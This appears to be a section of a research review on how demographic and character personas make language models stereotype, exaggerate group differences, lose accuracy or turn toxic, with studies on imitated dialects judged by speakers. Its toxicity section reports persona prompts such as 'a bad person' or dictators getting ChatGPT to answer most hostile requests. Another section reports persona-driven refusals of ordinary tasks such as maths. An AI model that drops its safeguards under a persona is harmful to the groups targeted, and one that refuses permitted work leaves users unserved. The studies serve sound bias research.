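The main objection to this research is that groups do differ. Many Middle Eastern women wear a hijab, and white people are more likely than others to have blue eyes. A method that detects differences between groups will pick up these facts as well as stereotypes. Lutz and colleagues accept that not every marked word reflects a stereotype.

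Whether a model exaggerates depends on what people in the group write. Suppose 30% of Middle Eastern women and 15% of white women mention religion when they describe themselves. A model that reproduced those rates could have "faith" as a marked word and be accurate. A model that mentioned religion in 90% of the Middle Eastern descriptions and 5% of the white ones would widen the gap from 15 percentage points to 85. Both models could produce the same marked word, so identifying the one that exaggerates requires comparing their rates with the human ones.

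*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) matches simulated survey respondents one to one with 14,000 real Europeans and reports that models can either exaggerate or understate the differences between personas.

Cheng and colleagues compared AI output with human writing for two groups. The human writing came from a 2022 experiment by Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea, in which Black and white Americans described both themselves and an imagined Black or white self. The descriptions of an imagined Black person contained the most stereotypes, so people also produce stereotypes when asked to play a role.

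GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more stereotypical words than these participants did. Cheng and colleagues had to return to a fixed list of stereotypes to show this, and the result depended heavily on a few mild words such as "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5 used words from the list of Black stereotypes more often for white personas than for Black ones. The comparison between the models and the participants is much weaker evidence than the marked words.

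### Comparison with people's own answers

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough comparison with people in *A Tale of Two Identities*. They asked Americans six questions about themselves, such as what an average day was like and what skills they had. After removing answers that AI might have written, they had 756 answers from 126 people. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as personas with the same demographics. Each model used four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with occupation and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

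The table shows some of the marked words for each group, with white personas or participants as the default.

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, atlanta, jazz, justice | skills, analytical, tech, friendly |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, wisdom, land | learn, business, festival, native |
| Asian | immigrant, kimchi, heritage, expectations | math, anime, patient, games |
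| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz | technical, science, god, hope |

The human answers support part of the objection, because they did differ between groups, and "math" and "anime" would look like stereotypes if a model had produced them. However, with only 26 Asian participants, one or two keen anime fans could have put "anime" on the list. The models mostly emphasised other things, particularly food, family origins and heritage.

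AI personas also combine too many stereotyped topics. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a persona of a 50-year-old African American woman that talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might bring up one or two of these. Each topic may be reasonable by itself, but the combination makes the persona a caricature.

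The researchers describe four kinds of harm:

- Stereotyping is reliance on conventional ideas about a group, such as resilience for Black people.
- Exoticism presents a group as foreign or colourful, as when a Hispanic persona keeps mentioning salsa.
- Erasure leaves out what makes people individual. In the race-only condition, the score for variety among Asian personas was 1.11, compared with 1.86 among Asian participants. For white people the gap was much smaller, at 1.68 and 1.92.
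- Benevolent bias is stereotyping in polite or admiring language. One classifier gave the Hispanic personas an average sentiment of 0.81, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the Hispanic participants 0.48.

Benevolent bias is a practical problem for developers, because a filter that looks for insults will let it through.

The comparison was not quite even, because the models were told to write as, say, a Black woman, while the participants answered as themselves. That instruction may explain some of the models' references to race. Adding more personal details to the prompt gave the models other things to write about, but the variety score, averaged across groups, rose only from 1.62 with race alone to 1.71 with a full profile. The participants scored 1.91. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used models that are now well out of date, so their figures may not apply to the chatbots of late 2026.

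### Asking people who know the group

Another way to decide whether a difference is a stereotype is to ask people who know the group well. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed ten caregivers and specialists Persona-L, a system that lets designers chat with simulated people with Down syndrome. Persona-L draws on published accounts of real lives and emphasises abilities over limitations.

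The participants found much of the content accurate, including the interests, daily routines and kinds of support the personas described. But the long, polished sentences and relentless cheerfulness made the personas seem artificial. One caregiver complained that "everything is just so pleasant and nobody would say this", and thought it suggested that people with Down syndrome have few emotions. The system was built to emphasise strengths, and it had reproduced the well-known flattering stereotype that people with Down syndrome are always cheerful.

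Wu and colleagues had also built an automatic detector that checks each sentence for stereotypes. It scored 99% on Down syndrome stereotypes in its own test, but GPT-4 had written most of the Down syndrome examples in the detector's data by expanding on 30 sentences. Checking single sentences also works poorly for finding constant cheerfulness, since any one cheerful sentence is harmless.

The participants sometimes disagreed about what was realistic. One thought most people with Down syndrome could not work as waiters, although ruling out such jobs could itself be a stereotype. Several objected that the personas could not be older than 40, which they took as an outdated assumption about life expectancy, but the designers set that limit because they had no data on older people. None of the ten participants had Down syndrome, so the study cannot show how people with the condition would judge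 the personas.

These studies differ a good deal in how well they can answer the objection about real differences:

| Study | Human comparison | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Descriptions by Black and white Americans | A rough test of exaggeration for two groups, using a fixed word list |
| Lutz and colleagues | None for self-descriptions | Comparing prompts and models, but not measuring exaggeration |
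| Sommerauer and colleagues | Reddit posts about stereotypes people say fit them | Little, without ordinary posts to compare them with |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Answers to the same questions by people with the same demographics | The most direct test of exaggeration, with small samples for each group |
| Amidei and colleagues | None, since GPT-4o filled in the questionnaires | Showing which groups a model associates with a trait, but not whether it is right |
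| Wu and colleagues | Judgements by ten caregivers and specialists | Finding faults that word counts miss, but not measuring how common they are |

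## Prompting experiments on toxic and harmful output

Models' stereotyped self-descriptions are mostly polite, so they reveal little about whether a group persona makes a model's output abusive, prejudiced or inaccurate. Researchers have tested those harms separately. Much of the evidence on toxicity comes from hostile personas, such as dictators, and readers can easily mistake it for evidence about demographic groups.

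### ChatGPT as a dictator

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, ran the first large experiment, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They used the system prompt to assign it 90 personas, telling it to speak exactly like each one and copy their style and words. Sixty-nine were historical figures, including 15 dictators. Twelve were ordinary names such as "Amit from India", and nine were bare descriptions such as "a bad person".

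The researchers asked each persona about more than 120 targets, including countries, religions, races and professions. Most requests were hostile, such as "Say something bad about" the target. They repeated each request five times, scored the replies from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, and kept the highest score.

| Persona | Average toxicity | Share of hostile requests answered |
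|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 59% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

Keeping the highest of five scores makes the model look worse than a typical reply would. If each reply has a 10% chance of being abusive, the chance that at least one of five is abusive is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The measure also mixes rudeness with willingness to answer, because a persona that refuses less often has more chances to produce a high score, even if its replies are no ruder.

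Toxicity also varied with the type of request. Across all personas, it averaged 0.28 for prompts beginning "Say something bad about" and 0.17 for those beginning "Say something about". When the model was only asked to continue existing text, toxicity was 0.16 for dictator personas and 0.09 with no persona.

Toxicity also varied with the target, in the opposite direction from what online abuse might suggest. Averaged over the personas, replies about Northern Europeans scored 0.29 and replies about Africans 0.10. Replies about men were more toxic than those about women. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that the human feedback used in post-training had reduced toxicity toward some groups more than others.

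### Hostile characters compared with group membership

In this experiment, a persona's character affected the score far more than its gender. "A bad person" scored 0.48 higher than "a normal person", while male personas scored only 0.04 higher than female ones (0.26 against 0.22).

The small gap in toxicity between male and female personas may not be an effect of gender, because the men and women were different historical people. Two male politicians, Richard Nixon and Nelson Mandela, differed much more, scoring 0.35 and 0.13. All the dictators were men, so they would have raised the male average if it included them. The researchers also asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "good" or "bad", and its answers had a 0.7 correlation with toxicity.

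Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment in Chinese with Qwen, Ernie, DeepSeek and Hunyuan. They translated most of the same personas, asked the models about 240 social groups and collected more than 1.4 million replies. They estimated how much each type of persona raised toxicity above the model's default. Personas of ancient dictators raised it by about 0.135 in Qwen and nearly 0.40 in DeepSeek, while several types of political leader had no clear effect in Hunyuan.

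In all four models, hostile descriptions such as "a nasty person" raised toxicity most, and "a good person" hardly changed it. "A normal person" was in between, which suggests that role-play adds some toxicity even when the character isn't hostile. There were exceptions, such as in Ernie, where playing male sports stars raised toxicity about as much as playing the bare descriptions, most of which were hostile.

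When asked to say something good about a group, Ernie gave replies more than 40 times as toxic with the persona "a dreadful person" as it did by default. This is the study's largest figure, but it needs some care because Ernie's default score was close to zero. A rise from 0.005 to 0.2 is a 40-fold increase, while the same rise starting from 0.1 would less than triple the score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that Perspective may miss cultural nuances in Chinese.

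Personas made some models refuse requests less often and others more often. Where refusal rates differed significantly between male and female personas, they were higher for female personas. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may associate women with caution, but they did not test this.

### Controlling for the wording of the prompt

Almost any change to a prompt changes a model's answers a little, so a difference between a persona and no persona may have nothing to do with who the persona is. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) accounted for this by comparing 162 personas with 30 control personas, all versions of "helpful assistant", on seven models, including GPT-4. The controls mostly stayed close to the results without a persona, while the other personas varied more on every task, so the identity in the prompt has an effect of its own.

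One task measured prejudice with a set of questions called BBQ. Some of the questions do not contain enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown", and any other answer either follows a stereotype or goes against it. The bias score for these questions is:

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown" − 1)

Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 such questions, and 15 of its other 20 answers follow the stereotype. Its score is 0.2 × (2 × 15/20 − 1), or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean the model always guessed and always followed the stereotype.

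The gap between the most and least biased personas, averaged over questions with and without enough information, ranged from about 2 percentage points in the smallest model to 9 in GPT-3.5. The "man" and "woman" personas were more biased than the "nonbinary person" and "transgender person" personas in every model. Personas tended to be less biased against their own group but less accurate about it, because they often chose their own group when the right answer was "unknown". For example, a gay persona might pick the gay person in the story without any evidence.

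The same researchers gave the personas a questionnaire on racist beliefs, scored from 1 to 5. Most personas scored about 3 or less. The exceptions were again hostile characters. In GPT-3.5, Benito Mussolini scored 4.61, "person with fascism ideology" 4.32 and Adolf Hitler 4.08.

Group membership had a clearer effect on refusals. Averaged across the models, "black person" led to a refusal 9.02% of the time, compared with 4.31% for "white person". The wording also mattered, as Gemma-7B refused 28.73% of requests as a "black person" but only 3.00% as an "african-american person". A filter that reacts to a particular word could explain this gap better than what the model has learned about the group. If a product used a persona with a high refusal rate, its users would have a chatbot that works less often.

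### Wrong answers

A persona can also make a model worse at answering factual questions. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 each of 19 personas, such as "a physically-disabled person" and "an Asian person", and tested it on 24 sets of questions in subjects including maths, law and medicine. They compared the results with those for a persona described only as "a human", which did no better or worse than no persona.

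When the model answered as a physically disabled person or a religious person, its accuracy fell by more than 35% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 60% correct to below 39%. It showed no significant overall drop when answering as a man, a woman or a Caucasian person. As an African person, it did significantly worse on only four of the 24 sets.

Some failures were openly stereotyped. When told to answer as a physically disabled person, the model often responded that it could not do mathematics, and such refusals made up 58% of that persona's errors. When asked directly whether disabled people are worse at maths, it answered that they are not. For personas defined by race, gender or politics, refusals made up less than 11% of errors. The rest were ordinary wrong answers, which a user would find harder to notice.

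Gupta and colleagues report that 80% of the personas did significantly worse on at least one set of questions. The figure for GPT-4-Turbo was 42%. A persona with no real effect could do significantly worse on one of the 24 sets by chance, so the size of the drops is better evidence. But the prompts may have contributed to the drops. One told the model to match the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which encourages it to guess how able a disabled person is. A companion bot's instructions would more likely describe a personality.

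Telling the model to avoid stereotypes had little or no effect. Giving the persona relevant expertise, for example by making it a physically disabled historian for history questions, reduced the gap considerably. But this works only if the developer knows in advance what users will ask.

Later results are less consistent with stereotypes. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) gave personas to three models carrying out tasks such as playing a card game or writing database queries. In the card game, DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 without a persona, 45.0 with a persona "from Africa" and 77.0 with a white persona. Qwen3-235B, however, scored lower with a white persona (37.9) than with a Black one (45.8), and scored 61.7 without a persona. On household tasks, none of the racial or regional personas lowered DeepSeek's score, and most raised it.

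Cao and colleagues compared each persona with a prompt without role-play, and used no control personas. In the card game, GPT-4o-mini did worse under all six racial and regional personas, including the white one. The instruction to play a role may have caused part of that drop, regardless of the group. The results show that a persona can make a model unreliable, but they are poor evidence that it does so by making the model follow stereotypes.

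Researchers have studied young personas less. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model to be a layperson, a young child or a toddler often made it less accurate on difficult academic questions. The toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. Real toddlers can't answer such questions, so this is hardly a stereotype, but it would still be a problem for a homework helper with a childlike voice. None of these experiments measured whether a teenage persona makes a model more toxic.

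### Judging evidence and news

People engage in motivated reasoning when they judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusion they want. In 2025, separate experiments by Dash and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues found that personas can bias models in a similar way. Dash's team based its personas on traits such as political affiliation and gender.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models show motivated reasoning without a persona. They gave ten models the materials from four earlier studies of political opinion, in which people's answers had shifted when, for example, they learned their party's position. The models' answers did not closely follow the human pattern in any of the four, so the bias in the 2025 experiments may come from the persona. But when they added demographic descriptions for some models in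 one of the studies, they still did not find human-like reasoning.

The most recent study, *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026), tested four small current models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. Each model read 600 headlines as 12 personas, which were Black, white or Asian, male or female, and 25 or 60 years old. It then chose how the persona would feel on six scales, one of which offered calm, neutral or angry. Some prompts also labeled the headline as true or false.

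The models gave Black personas more negative feelings than white ones in 82 of the 84 comparisons where the difference was significant. Before the headlines were labelled, the median odds ratio was 0.68, so if a white persona had a 50% chance of a rating above a given level, a Black persona would have about a 40% chance. Labelling a false headline as false made most of the models' ratings much more positive, but it widened the racial gap on five of the six scales in GPT-5.4 mini. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap narrowed or reversed. Age had no consistent effect.

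The gap was almost the same for the 558 headlines that had nothing to do with race, immigration or policing, so headlines on those topics, which might reasonably worry a Black reader more, don't explain most of it. Some of the largest differences were in anger, which fits the old stereotype of Black people as angry.

This experiment is better evidence about group membership than the comparison of historical figures, because its prompts differed only in the persona's race, gender or age. It shows that race alone could still change a model's output in 2026. But the experiment did not measure toxicity, and choosing "angry" from a list differs from writing something abusive.

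### When a classifier mistakes dialect for abuse

A group voice can also receive a higher toxicity score without being more abusive. Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled, and they also learn the labellers' prejudices. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019, researchers found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English (AAE). Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a bias in the same direction in all five collections they tested. Later work found that labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

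Features other than dialect can also raise toxicity scores. A widely used scoring service rated the accounts of many American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Classifiers can also treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse, because such names often appear in abusive training examples. In persona experiments, a model playing a gay man is likely to mention being gay, which could raise its toxicity score even when the output is harmless.

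Deshpande and colleagues asked ChatGPT to copy each person's way of speaking, so some of their scores may include this error. The persona of the boxer Muhammad Ali scored about three times as toxic as the default. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote as Ali that the members of a profession "ain't nothing but" a bunch of "click-happy fools". This would be an insult in any dialect, but the grammar may have raised the score. Dialect is unlikely to explain the high scores of the dictator personas, since copying a dictator's speech doesn't call for AAE.

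Researchers can estimate how much dialect alone raises a classifier's toxicity score by scoring the same message in standard English and in African American English (AAE). Suppose a model's ordinary answers have an average toxicity score of 0.10, and its answers in an AAE voice average 0.22. The researchers then rewrite the ordinary answers in AAE without changing what they say, and the rewritten answers average 0.18. About 0.08 of the 0.12 rise comes from the classifier's reaction to the dialect, and only 0.04 may reflect more abusive content. The split is approximate because the classifier may react differently to dialect in text that is already rude.

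Comparing unrelated texts in two dialects is a weaker check than comparing rewritten pairs, because the texts can also differ in topic and tone. *How AI Fails* (2025), for example, tested a classifier on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. Rewritten pairs avoid this problem if speakers of the dialect confirm that both versions mean the same thing. Those speakers can also rate some of the replies, which shows whether high scores reflect anything they find abusive.

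Perspective API will be unavailable for such checks after December 31, 2026, its last day of service according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that the API's operators updated it without keeping numbered versions, so nobody can reproduce the older scores exactly. To compare a new model with the ChatGPT of 2023, researchers will have to rescore ChatGPT's saved replies with a different classifier.

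## Imitated dialect and slang, judged by the people who speak it

Toxicity classifiers can mistake a dialect for abuse, so they are poorly suited to evaluating a chatbot that imitates a dialect. People who speak the dialect can say whether the imitation is accurate and whether it mocks them. They can also say whether they want a chatbot to use their dialect at all, even accurately.

### When a chatbot copies the user's dialect

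Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 everyday messages in ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. GPT-3.5 answered with and without an instruction to match the message's style and tone, while GPT-4 answered only with it. Native speakers of each variety then rated a total of 879 examples on five-point scales for stereotyping, warmth, comprehension and six other qualities.

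Speakers of the eight non-standard varieties rated GPT-3.5's ordinary replies 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning than speakers of the standard varieties did. When GPT-3.5 imitated the eight varieties, the stereotyping ratings rose by another 10%, and speakers thought the model understood them less well. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better comprehension, but speakers rated them 14% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's.

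These differences are modest, since a 10% rise would take an average rating from 2.0 to 2.2. Speakers of standard American and British English, which are not stigmatised, also rated GPT-4's imitations 39% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's, so GPT-4 seems to have exaggerated whatever style it copied. Fleisig and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, so they cannot show how much of its stereotyping came from the imitation.

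The speakers' comments varied a good deal. One Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was responding "like people like me", while another felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit". A Singaporean found some very exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy". Most of the raters lived in Europe or North America, and people in Lagos or Singapore might have judged the responses differently.

### Too much of some features and too little of others

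Ratings show that an imitation is flawed but don't identify the flaws. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) counted seven grammatical features of AAE in text by people and by models. The human text came from 272 interviews in the Corpus of Regional African American Language and about 110,000 tweets. Gemma 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini each wrote 1,000 imaginary interviews and a large collection of tweets. The table shows the frequency of four of these features per 10,000 interview sentences.

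| Feature | Example | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | I ain't doing all that | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| Repeated negatives | I don't never have no problems | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Be" for habits | He be doing too much | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| "Done" for completed actions | I done lost my wallet | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |

The models overused some features of AAE and underused others. Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as the real speakers, while GPT-4o-mini hardly used it. But GPT-4o-mini left out "is" and "are", as in "Your mama a weight-lifter", almost twice as often as people did. These differences also changed with the setting. GPT-4o-mini used the habitual "be" less than half as often as people did in interviews, but twice as often in tweets.

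The counts for rare features are less reliable than they look. Dunlap and McCoy used software to find each feature, and report that it classified 99% of sentences correctly for the habitual "be". But only about 0.3% of the real speakers' sentences contained that feature, so software that never found it would have been right about 99.7% of the time. The result for "ain't" is the most reliable, because the software only had to recognise a word.

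Dunlap and McCoy also read ten interviews generated by each model. They often found single-parent homes, poverty and violent neighbourhoods, with basketball or the army as a way out. The tone was sometimes oddly upbeat. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's sentences had an average sentiment of 0.26, compared with 0.14 for the human text. The other two models scored 0.15 and 0.16, so the unusual cheerfulness was mainly in GPT-4o-mini's interviews. Dunlap and McCoy did not read the real interviews for the same themes, and some of the real speakers may well have talked about hardship too.

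But the models' tweets were generally free of these themes. The prompts may explain the difference. In the interviews, the model had to be an African American man or woman from a particular city telling a life story, while the tweets only had to be in AAE and about everyday topics. This fits the theory that naming a group brings in stereotypes more readily than asking for a style. But a tweet also has little room for a life story, so the comparison is only suggestive.

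All three models are old, but newer ones still exaggerate. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write like English-language writers from 1831 to 1930. A typical prompt might ask for an answer from "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". When GPT-6 wrote in the style of a given year, a classifier trained to date texts usually placed its writing within four years of that year. But GPT-6 scored only 23.7 out of 100 for authenticity on a second classifier, which was trained to tell authentic period texts from imitations.

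GPT-6 tended to overdo the features that make prose sound old to modern readers. Characters in its fiction said "thee" and "thou" where real Victorians would not have, and its female characters could be exaggeratedly pious. The piety is a stereotype in the content, and it appeared in prose whose style was accurate enough to identify the period. No Victorians are alive to judge the results, so this is evidence about the quality of the imitations and not about anyone's reaction to them.

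In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues also showed reasoning models one of their own weak answers beside an authentic one, and the models picked the authentic text 71% to 84% of the time. A developer might therefore have a model check its draft for caricature before sending it, although none of these studies has tried this with a living dialect.

### Features to understand but not to use

One cause of exaggeration may be that developers assume a chatbot should use every feature that speakers use. Many developers rely on eWAVE, an atlas by linguists of 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties of English. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments on these features for nine national varieties, each from a linguist who was a native speaker or, where none could be found, from three other annotators. The annotators said how common each feature was among speakers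 and whether a chatbot should use it.

The speakers rejected up to 90% of the features for a chatbot, depending on the variety. For example, they all agreed that people often use "like" as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but that a chatbot should not. They also disagreed with the eWAVE atlas about what people say today. An earlier system based on eWAVE had produced the supposedly Irish question "Thou have any tips for keeping sheets neat", which Irish annotators called archaic. GPT-6 made the same mistake with its Victorians.

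Oh and colleagues then tested the distinction on other native speakers of Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English, three for each variety. These speakers compared two versions of a chatbot's reply, one with the grammar that people use and one with only the grammar that the annotators had approved for a chatbot. On average, they preferred the version limited to approved grammar in 81% of pairs and the other version in 4%. The first figure ranged from 53% for Indian English to 99% for Irish English.

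A restrained reply can still sound local because it keeps the place's spelling and vocabulary. An Irish version might mention the "hot press", which Americans would call a linen closet. The test showed that speakers prefer a light dialect to a heavy one, but nobody compared either version with a reply in standard American English, so it did not show whether they want a dialect at all.

### Slang and young people

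Youth slang changes faster than dialect grammar, which makes it harder to imitate. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary with more than 58,000 examples of slang generated by GPT-4o and Llama 3. Given a free choice, the models mostly invented words, while the dictionary's entries were more evenly divided between new words and old words with new meanings.

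Common words in the dictionary's definitions also concerned sex, money and swearing, while those in GPT-4o's included "energy", "excitement" and "laughter". Wu and Sun suggest that post-training steers models away from taboo subjects. If so, the training that keeps a chatbot polite would also make its slang sound artificially cheerful. The comparison covers slang in general, though, and no young people judged the results.

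*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which American middle-school pupils joined anonymous group chats with an equal number of GPT-4o-mini chatbots, each impersonating one of the players. The software drafted each message and then rewrote it to match the impersonated pupil's earlier messages, turning "No, I am the real Carlos" into something like "nah fam its me fr fr". The pupils then voted on who was a chatbot.

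Participants got better at spotting the chatbot impostors with practice, even though the chatbots had more personal information later on. At first they looked mainly for clues in the language, and later they relied more on what they knew about each other. The groups were small, and spotting an impostor is different from disliking a chatbot that openly uses slang. Neither study asked young people whether they want a chatbot to talk like them.

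### Black Americans' ratings of AAE written by models

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable judgements of imitated AAE. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral two to five examples of real AAE, then had the model continue the beginnings of real interviews and tweets in AAE. They showed 228 Black Americans either the model's continuation or the real one, without revealing which it was. The participants rated their agreement with statements about it on a scale from −2 to 2.

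| Statement about the interview text | Real speakers | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains features of AAE | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| It sounds like something a Black American would say | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| It sounds like someone mocking AAE | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| I would be offended if a chatbot said this | −0.78 | −0.86 | −0.53 | −0.86 |

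Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as real speech, and that participants on average did not find it mocking. But participants also found more AAE in the models' text than in the words of Black Americans, as one would expect if the models were exaggerating. The researchers acknowledge that some speakers might find this excessive.

These ratings seem to contradict Dunlap and McCoy's counts, in which the same model, GPT-4o-mini, hardly used "ain't". The examples of real AAE may have improved the model's grammar. Readers may also respond to things that Dunlap and McCoy did not count, such as catchphrases and spellings that imitate pronunciation. Speakers' ratings and grammatical counts therefore measure different things, and an imitation can do well on one and badly on the other.

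The tweets were less successful. Participants slightly agreed that Llama's tweets sounded like mockery (0.14) but disagreed that the real ones did (−0.79). On average, they were close to neutral about whether Llama's tweets would offend them.

An acceptable average rating can hide bad cases. In one interview, the speaker was discussing whether they liked a child's school, but Llama's continuation brought up tough neighbourhoods and included the line "once you start seeing the beauty, you start appreciating the struggle". One participant strongly agreed that this sounded like mockery. The content was as much at fault as the dialect, because the question about a school didn't call for a speech about resilience. In another case, a participant took Mixtral's phrase "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate" as mockery, and the obvious problem there is the spelling.

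### Trust, reliance and satisfaction

People who find a chatbot's dialect authentic may still not want its advice. *Not Like Us, Hunty* tested this with 498 speakers of AAE and 487 users of queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For one video, an assistant offered suggestions in standard English, and for the other it used AAE or queer slang. The suggestions left out the actual answer so that participants would judge how the assistant spoke, not whether it was right. Participants could accept each suggestion or rely on their own memory, and the study measured reliance as the share of suggestions they accepted.

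The study reports its results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If trust ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of 0.2 would mean a difference of 0.3 points. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Users of queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12 in favour of standard English | No significant difference |
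| Trust | 0.19 in favour of standard English | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 in favour of standard English | No significant difference |
| Frustration | 0.21 lower with standard English | 0.25 lower with standard English |
| Sense of a social presence | No significant difference | 0.23 in favour of slang |
| Overall preference | 0.44 in favour of standard English | No significant difference |

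AAE speakers clearly preferred the standard assistant when they had to choose, but it changed their behaviour only slightly. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people trust a system more when it talks like them.

The researchers suggest that the two groups differed because many AAE speakers learn the dialect at home as their first language, while people usually pick up queer slang later in life. Someone might well be more protective of the speech they grew up with. The way the researchers generated the slang may also have mattered, because they had GPT-4 imitate drag performers such as RuPaul, so participants were judging a theatrical version of it. One participant enjoyed being called "diva", while another complained that even people who use the slang do not talk like that constantly.

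The main figures come only from the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised that the assistant was using their variety, so they leave out anyone who found the imitation too poor to recognise. The experiment was also closer to an exam than to a chat, which probably favoured standard English. Many of the AAE speakers' comments praised the standard English assistant for being clear and formal.

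### An African American voice with standard wording

The experiment in *Finding A Voice* largely rules out the content of the messages as the reason people dislike chatbots that write AAE. The researchers took 100 finished dialogues, in which a character such as a doctor or a teacher played the chatbot's part, and had three models translate that character's lines into light, medium or heavy AAE. The translations were meant to keep the message the same. Twelve university students who regularly used AAE rated the results.

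Standard English scored best on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and fit with the chatbot's role. The students found the light and medium versions grammatical, faithful to the original and about as inoffensive as standard English, but they still preferred the standard version. Heavy AAE did worst. It differed from the lighter versions mainly in its spelling, which imitated pronunciation more than three times in an average turn.

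The prompts asked for the speech of a middle-aged African American woman, but the raters also noticed that most of the models wrote AAE that sounded like a young man's, a fault that counting grammatical features would miss. This may be because models learn AAE from sources such as social media and hip-hop lyrics.

Speech gave a different result. The researchers used software to read the dialogues aloud in a voice copied from an African American interviewee, and eight students compared it with a standard American voice. The African American voice did better, and it did best with standard wording. Listeners found that version easier to communicate with, more like themselves and better suited to its role. With light AAE, the same voice also scored higher than the standard voice on warmth, similarity to the listener and willingness to engage. Heavy AAE again did worse on most measures.

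One explanation for the contrast is that writing has no natural way to show an accent. To sound African American in text, a model has to respell words, and speakers seem to dislike respelling most, both here and in Mixtral's interview. A voice can carry the accent without changing the words. Many Black Americans also use standard grammar with an African American accent in formal settings, so the combination is familiar.

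The improvement was fairly small, however, and there were only eight students. Each accent came from only one speaker, so the listeners may simply have liked one person's voice better than the other's. None of the listeners talked to the chatbots themselves.

### Exclusion and appropriation

Researchers disagree about what this means for developers. Some argue that a chatbot that speaks only the standard variety excludes people by presenting that variety as the normal way to talk. Sandoval and colleagues think that offering African American English would give Black Americans better service and make their way of speaking more visible, and that these benefits outweigh the risks.

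Part of the case for inclusion is that machines should understand how people talk. Black Americans often have to change how they talk before a machine understands them. Sandoval and colleagues cite 2020 tests of commercial speech recognition in which the error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. This is a serious form of exclusion, but a developer can fix it without making the machine reply in AAE. *DialectLLM* draws this distinction between features to understand and features to use. The evidence that people suffer when a chatbot misunderstands their dialect is much stronger than the evidence that they suffer when it answers in standard English.

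The opposing view is that a company that has its model mimic a dialect is appropriating something that belongs to a community. Dunlap and McCoy point to the worry that AI companies profit from the work of Black artists without crediting or paying them. They leave open whether anyone should build models that reproduce AAE at all. *Not Like Us, Hunty* suggests that people may see a dialect as the property of those who identify with the group, which a machine can never do. One participant particularly objected to AAE from an AI programmed by someone who isn't Black.

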